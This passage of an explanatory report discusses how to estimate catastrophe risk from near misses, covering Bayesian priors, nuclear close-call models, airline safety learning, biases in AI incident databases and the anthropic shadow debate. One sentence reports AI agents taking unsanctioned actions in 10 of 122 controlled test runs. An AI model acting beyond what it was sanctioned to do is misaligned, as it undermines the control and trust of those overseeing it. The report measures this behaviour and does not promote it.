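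(n/T) × 1/(n + 2)

A uniform prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary events to the record, one that ended in catastrophe and one that ended safely. A record of n events without a catastrophe then becomes a record of one catastrophe among n + 2 events.

The Chatham House list of nuclear close calls has 13 cases over 40 years, or 0.325 a year. Each case had an estimated 1 in 15 chance of ending in nuclear use, so the annual risk is about 2.2%. The table gives results for other counts and for two other priors.

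| Near misses in 40 years | Annual risk, uniform prior | Annual risk, Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior | Annual risk, Beta(1, 99) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 13 | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 1.25% |

With a uniform prior, going from 13 near misses to 100 hardly changes the estimate. Each new near miss raises the estimated frequency of near misses and lowers the estimated chance that one becomes a catastrophe by almost the same proportion. The estimate never exceeds 2.5% a year, which is the one imaginary catastrophe from the prior divided by 40 years. A reviewer who ignored near misses and initially treated all annual rates of catastrophe as equally likely would also get 2.5% from 40 years without a catastrophe. A long list of near misses therefore adds nothing to the evidence from those 40 years unless the reviewer also knows how dangerous each event was.

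The other priors are also beta distributions. Using Beta(*a*, *b*) is like adding *a* imaginary catastrophes and *b* imaginary safe endings to the record, so the second factor becomes *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Statisticians often use Beta(0.5, 0.5) when they know little. With 13 near misses, it nearly halves the estimate from the uniform prior. Beta(1, 99) suits someone who already thinks that about 1% of such events end in catastrophe. Their estimate from the same record is less than a seventh of the one from the uniform prior.

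Even with the prior settled, the estimate is very uncertain. For 13 near misses and a uniform prior, the middle 90% of possible values runs from about 0.1% to 6.3% a year. This range doesn't account for doubt about whether 13 is the right count.

### Adding up the danger of each event

A reviewer who can estimate the danger of each near miss separately does not need a prior on the average chance. The annual risk is then the sum of the individual probabilities divided by T. Suppose ten of 13 near misses each had a 0.1% chance of becoming a catastrophe, two had a 1% chance each and one had a 10% chance. The sum is 0.13, and dividing by 40 gives about 0.3% a year. The worst event contributes more than three-quarters of that. Another 87 events with a 0.01% chance each would raise the annual risk by only 0.02 percentage points.

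Risk analysts call this a precursor-based estimator, and it can be much steadier than counting catastrophes. Suppose there are 100 near misses over 40 years, each with a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe, so that one catastrophe is expected. There is a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. Counting only catastrophes would give a risk estimate of zero in the first case and at least twice the true risk in the second. Adding up the probabilities gives one catastrophe in 40 years in both cases, provided the probabilities are right.

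Adding up each event's estimated probability of catastrophe can give a badly wrong total if reviewers start their estimates at different points in the causal chain. Suppose a fault occurs 100 times, and two independent barriers, each with a 10% chance of failing, stand between it and a catastrophe. On average, one catastrophe will follow. Now suppose analysts use what happened in each event, treating a barrier that failed as certain to fail but giving a barrier that held its ordinary 10% chance of failing. American nuclear regulators do this when they score a single event. On average, the analysts will give 81 events a probability of 0.01, 18 events 0.1 and one event 1. The total is 3.61, more than three times the one catastrophe expected.

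Those scores are still useful for ranking single events, but their total is too high because the analysts count a barrier's actual failures in full, then add a chance of failure for each time it held. They can avoid this by starting every estimate at the same moment, such as when the fault occurs. The sum is then 100 × 0.01 = 1.

The simple count is also misleading when some near misses are more serious than others. Adding 12 trivial events to a list with one serious event raises the uniform-prior estimate from 0.8% to 2.2%, although the actual risk has not changed. Campaigners who compile lists have a reason to include weak cases, just as their opponents have a reason to leave out serious ones.

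When near misses share a cause, the later ones can provide less evidence about future risk. The false alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 came from the same faulty equipment, and the officers on duty for the second knew about the first. The second alarm was therefore a weaker test of whether officers would dismiss a convincing new one. Barriers can also weaken together during a crisis. If 12 false alarms in calm years each had a 0.1% chance of leading to war and one during a crisis had a 5% chance, the crisis alarm would account for about 80% of the total danger, and a perfect record in calm years would provide little evidence about that alarm's risk.

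Evidence that one safety system is weak may also be a reason to trust similar systems less. In 1998 Woojune Yi and Vicki Bier proposed a way to account for this when analysing precursors. They built the links between systems into the prior using copulas, which are functions that describe how uncertain quantities depend on each other.

### Two models of nuclear war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how likely the United States or Russia is to launch missiles because it mistakes a false alarm for an attack. The paper multiplies the rate of false alarms by the chance that officers would pass an alarm up to the top-level conference and the chance that leaders would then launch.

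They based the rate on American figures from 1977 to 1983. Each year, officers held between 43 and 255 low-level conferences to check possible missile warnings, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. No American alarm is known to have reached the top level, so the researchers used the same uniform prior for that step as in the calculation above.

In the preprint, which differs in detail from the published article, the average estimate was about 2% a year and the median about 0.9%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. When the researchers assumed that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%. In the main version, crises accounted for about half the risk, even though the researchers assumed that a crisis was likely to occur only about once every few decades and last less than a month.

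When Barrett and colleagues assumed that there had been fewer false alarms in the past, the estimated risk fell less than proportionally. Fewer past alarms meant fewer occasions on which officers had declined to raise one to the top level, so the estimated chance that they would raise a given alarm to that level went up. An engineer who halves the number of future false alarms doesn't change the past record, and can expect the risk from them to fall by about half.

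Barrett and colleagues also checked their model against history. Thirty-seven years without such a war rule out, with 95% confidence, an annual risk above about 8%. This test is weak because it barely distinguishes between lower risks. The chance of 37 years without a war would be 47% if the true risk were 2% a year, and 93% if it were 0.2%, so the record favours the lower figure by only about two to one.

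The researchers advised readers to give more weight to ranges and overall trends than to particular results. For example, they compared the present situation with one in which both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to check a warning. The median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3%. The comparison can be useful even if both figures are too high, as long as they are too high by a similar factor. A government deciding how much to spend on the change would still need to know the actual risk.

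*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 scenarios for nuclear war, collects 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, and reviews an earlier model by Martin Hellman (2008) of a crisis like the one over Cuba. Hellman estimated that events that could start such a crisis happen 0.06 times a year, and that a third of these events lead to one. He had no record for the last two steps, the first use of a nuclear weapon and escalation to full-scale war, so he gave each a chance of between 10% and 50%. Multiplying these figures gives an annual risk of full-scale war from such a crisis of between 0.02% and 0.5%.

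That 25-fold range comes entirely from the last two steps, but Baum and colleagues point out that the first two are uncertain too. Hellman found only three possible starting events in about 50 years, and with slightly different luck there could have been one or five.

"A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War" lists 60 incidents but gives no probability, because experts disagree about how close each one came to war. This was sensible, since adding incidents to the count barely changes the estimate. Even if all 60 had been close calls within the same 40 years, a uniform prior on the chance that a close call leads to war would give a risk of 2.4% a year, compared with 2.2% for Chatham House's 13. Historians could contribute more by narrowing the range of plausible probabilities for the three or four worst cases than by finding another 50 mild ones.

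### When people learn from near misses

All these calculations are based on past near misses, but people may respond to a near miss by removing its cause. In that case, a long list of past near misses makes the future look more dangerous than it is.

Commercial aviation is a good place to study near misses because fatal accidents are now too rare to teach airlines much. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) reported that American airlines learned mainly from kinds of near miss that had already caused accidents. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), the airlines also improved after accidents, whether their own or another airline's.

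Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) lists fires on board and ice on the wings as familiar kinds of near miss. Airlines paid less attention to aircraft rolling on a runway when they should have been standing still, a kind of near miss that had not yet caused an accident.

A reviewer should therefore treat events that led to changes differently from events that didn't. A fire may be a poor guide to next year's risk if the airline has since changed its equipment. But when an aircraft rolls forward and nothing changes afterwards, the same thing could happen again tomorrow, and the crew may have become complacent. For each near miss on a list, the reviewer can write down what people changed afterwards and reduce the event's weight only if the change would have stopped it. Retraining the pilots, for example, isn't a reason to reduce the weight if the brakes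 were at fault.

Madsen also suggested that airlines look for events they once considered unacceptable but that now happen often. A drop in reports can be misleading, because crews may stop reporting events they have come to see as normal.

### Why counts of AI incidents mislead

The number of recorded AI incidents can rise because AI systems cause harm more often per use, because people use them more, or because people report a larger share of incidents, and the count alone doesn't show which of these caused the rise.

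Suppose a database records 10 AI incidents one year and 40 the next. If people reported 20% of incidents in the first year and 40% in the second, after press coverage and a new law, the actual number doubled from 50 to 100. If use of AI tripled over the same period, the risk per use fell by a third. "Four times as many incidents", "twice as much harm" and "a third safer" could all describe the same two years. A customer deciding whether to use a product needs to know the risk per use, but a government concerned about catastrophe needs to know the total.

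*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well public counts of incidents track the actual number. It compares the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection that relies mainly on press reports, with records from California, where companies testing self-driving cars must report collisions within ten days and the miles driven every year.

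From January 2019 to February 2025, the database never listed more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays in press coverage raised it to 0.20 at most. When each source was used to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", the phases matched in 15% of the months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

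The two records covered somewhat different incidents. The database included a few incidents outside California and some with Tesla cars under human supervision, while the state's records included minor collisions that few journalists would report. The article also counts 85 months in a period that contains only 74, which is a reason for some caution about its exact figures. But the two records match so poorly that a reviewer shouldn't use the database's monthly counts as a substitute for collision data.

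Judging whether the cars became safer requires mileage data as well as a count of incidents. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed almost flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it isn't good evidence that the cars became safer.

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know an industry can learn more from the database than a statistical program can. They read the reports and identified two turning points, when the self-driving car company Cruise arrived in California in 2022 and when it withdrew after an incident in 2023. But they had already analysed the state's records and knew what had happened to Cruise. A fairer test would give the reports to experts on another industry's AI systems before anyone had seen the official data.

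Near misses are even less likely than harmful incidents to reach a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes five filters that an incident must pass to be counted. Someone must be able to detect the harm and recognise it as an AI failure, the information must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. A near miss often fails at the first filter because there is no harm to detect. If half of the incidents that reach each filter pass it, about 3% get through all five. If 60% pass each one, about 8% get through, so the count would be 2.5 times as high even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

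The filters also favour certain kinds of incident. A database will probably include a chatbot's shocking answer to an American user but miss a credit-scoring system that quietly disadvantages some postcodes in a country where few people speak English. It can therefore contain many embarrassing incidents but few of those most relevant to a catastrophe. New reporting duties will change the mix again, and a jump in recorded incidents after a law takes effect does not by itself show that the danger has risen.

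Better severity ratings would help, but even experts find severity hard to rate. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are a small sample, and the reviewers could use only the reports in the database. But they were rating harm that had mostly happened, which should be easier than rating harm that might have happened.

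The short history of AI agents creates a further problem. If a reviewer counts ten near misses in one year and applies the uniform prior, the formula gives 10 × 1/12, or 0.83 catastrophes a year. This is far too high, and nearly all of it comes from the one imaginary catastrophe that the prior adds, which is now spread over one year instead of 40. A longer record wouldn't fully solve this, because the models of five years ago have little in common with today's.

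For AI agents, controlled tests are a better source of rates than incident databases because they also count the runs in which nothing went wrong. The AI Security Institute, for example, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. A company could calculate a similar rate for ordinary use if it recorded how many tasks its agents carried out, how many near misses its staff found and how hard they looked. It could then add up the estimated danger of each near miss without relying on an imagined catastrophe.

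### Whether survivors see too few catastrophes

The calculations above treat the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of safety. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this evidence is misleading for events that could kill everyone. However likely extinction was, anyone alive to study the past will find that humanity survived.

"Anthropic Shadow" argues that people can underestimate the risk of a catastrophe because they can only observe histories in which they survived. Suppose a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Only one in 11 of the histories in which people survive contains an eruption, so survivors who relied on that frequency would estimate the chance at about 9% instead of 50%. The paper is mainly about natural dangers such as eruptions and asteroids, but Baum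 and colleagues cite it as a reason to think that nuclear war is more likely than its historical frequency suggests.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that people's survival for many generations is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, since they would probably not have lasted this long if eruptions were common and usually fatal. Once people know they survived, a low number of past eruptions is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because survivors would tend to see few eruptions anyway. Thomas argued that these two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a fair estimate, and that people who correct it upwards overlook the evidence from survival.

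In one of his examples, Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. His dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but this time it never does. Jacob learns nothing more about the coin from the silence because he has counted the heads. If he hadn't, the silence would be evidence that there were few. Similarly, someone who knows how many eruptions there were learns nothing more about their rate from the fact that none was fatal.

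The obvious objection is that if the dog had barked, Jacob would have been there to hear it, while nobody would be there after a fatal eruption. Thomas answers by imagining an observer on Mars, who would survive whatever happened on Earth. He argues that she and a person on Earth should reach the same estimate because they know the same facts about the eruptions. He acknowledges that part of his argument depends on disputed views about how people should reason from their own existence.

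The equations in *Anthropic Shadow* give Thomas some support. In a more general model, Ćirković and colleagues use uniform priors for the chance of a disaster and for the chance that it is fatal. From this model, one can calculate the average estimate of each chance after k survived disasters in N periods. The average for the chance of a disaster is (k + 1)/(N + 2), which is close to the observed frequency when there are many periods. The average for the chance that a disaster is fatal is 1/(k + 2), the same formula as for near misses.

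A reviewer can use near-miss counts without correcting for survival if Thomas is right, but if Ćirković and colleagues are right, the true rate of near misses is higher than the recorded rate, usually by very little. In their model, the correction multiplies the count by at most one divided by the chance of survival. If each near miss has a 1% chance of killing everyone who could later study it, the multiplier is at most 1/0.99, so the count is at most about 1% too low. Most nuclear close calls and AI incidents would need even less correction, because many people would probably survive the catastrophe, so the dispute matters far more for asteroids than for false alarms.

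A more ordinary kind of survivorship bias can distort a near-miss estimate much more. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 and finds that none has died of a heart attack. This is almost no evidence about their diet, because the researcher chose people who were still alive. A reviewer makes the same mistake by collecting only incidents that ended well and treating the lack of disasters among them as evidence that the barriers are strong.

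To avoid underestimating the risk, the reviewer has to define the dangerous event without mentioning how it ended. For runways, the list should contain every case in which two aircraft were on course to collide, whether or not they did. Suppose there were 50 such cases and two ended in a collision. With a uniform prior, the 48 near misses alone give a 1 in 50 chance that such a case ends in a collision, while all 50 cases give 3 in 52, nearly three times as high. No false alarm has yet started a nuclear war, so lists of nuclear close calls aren't missing any disasters of that kind. Lists of AI near misses may well be missing some, because incidents that cause serious harm usually go into a different database.
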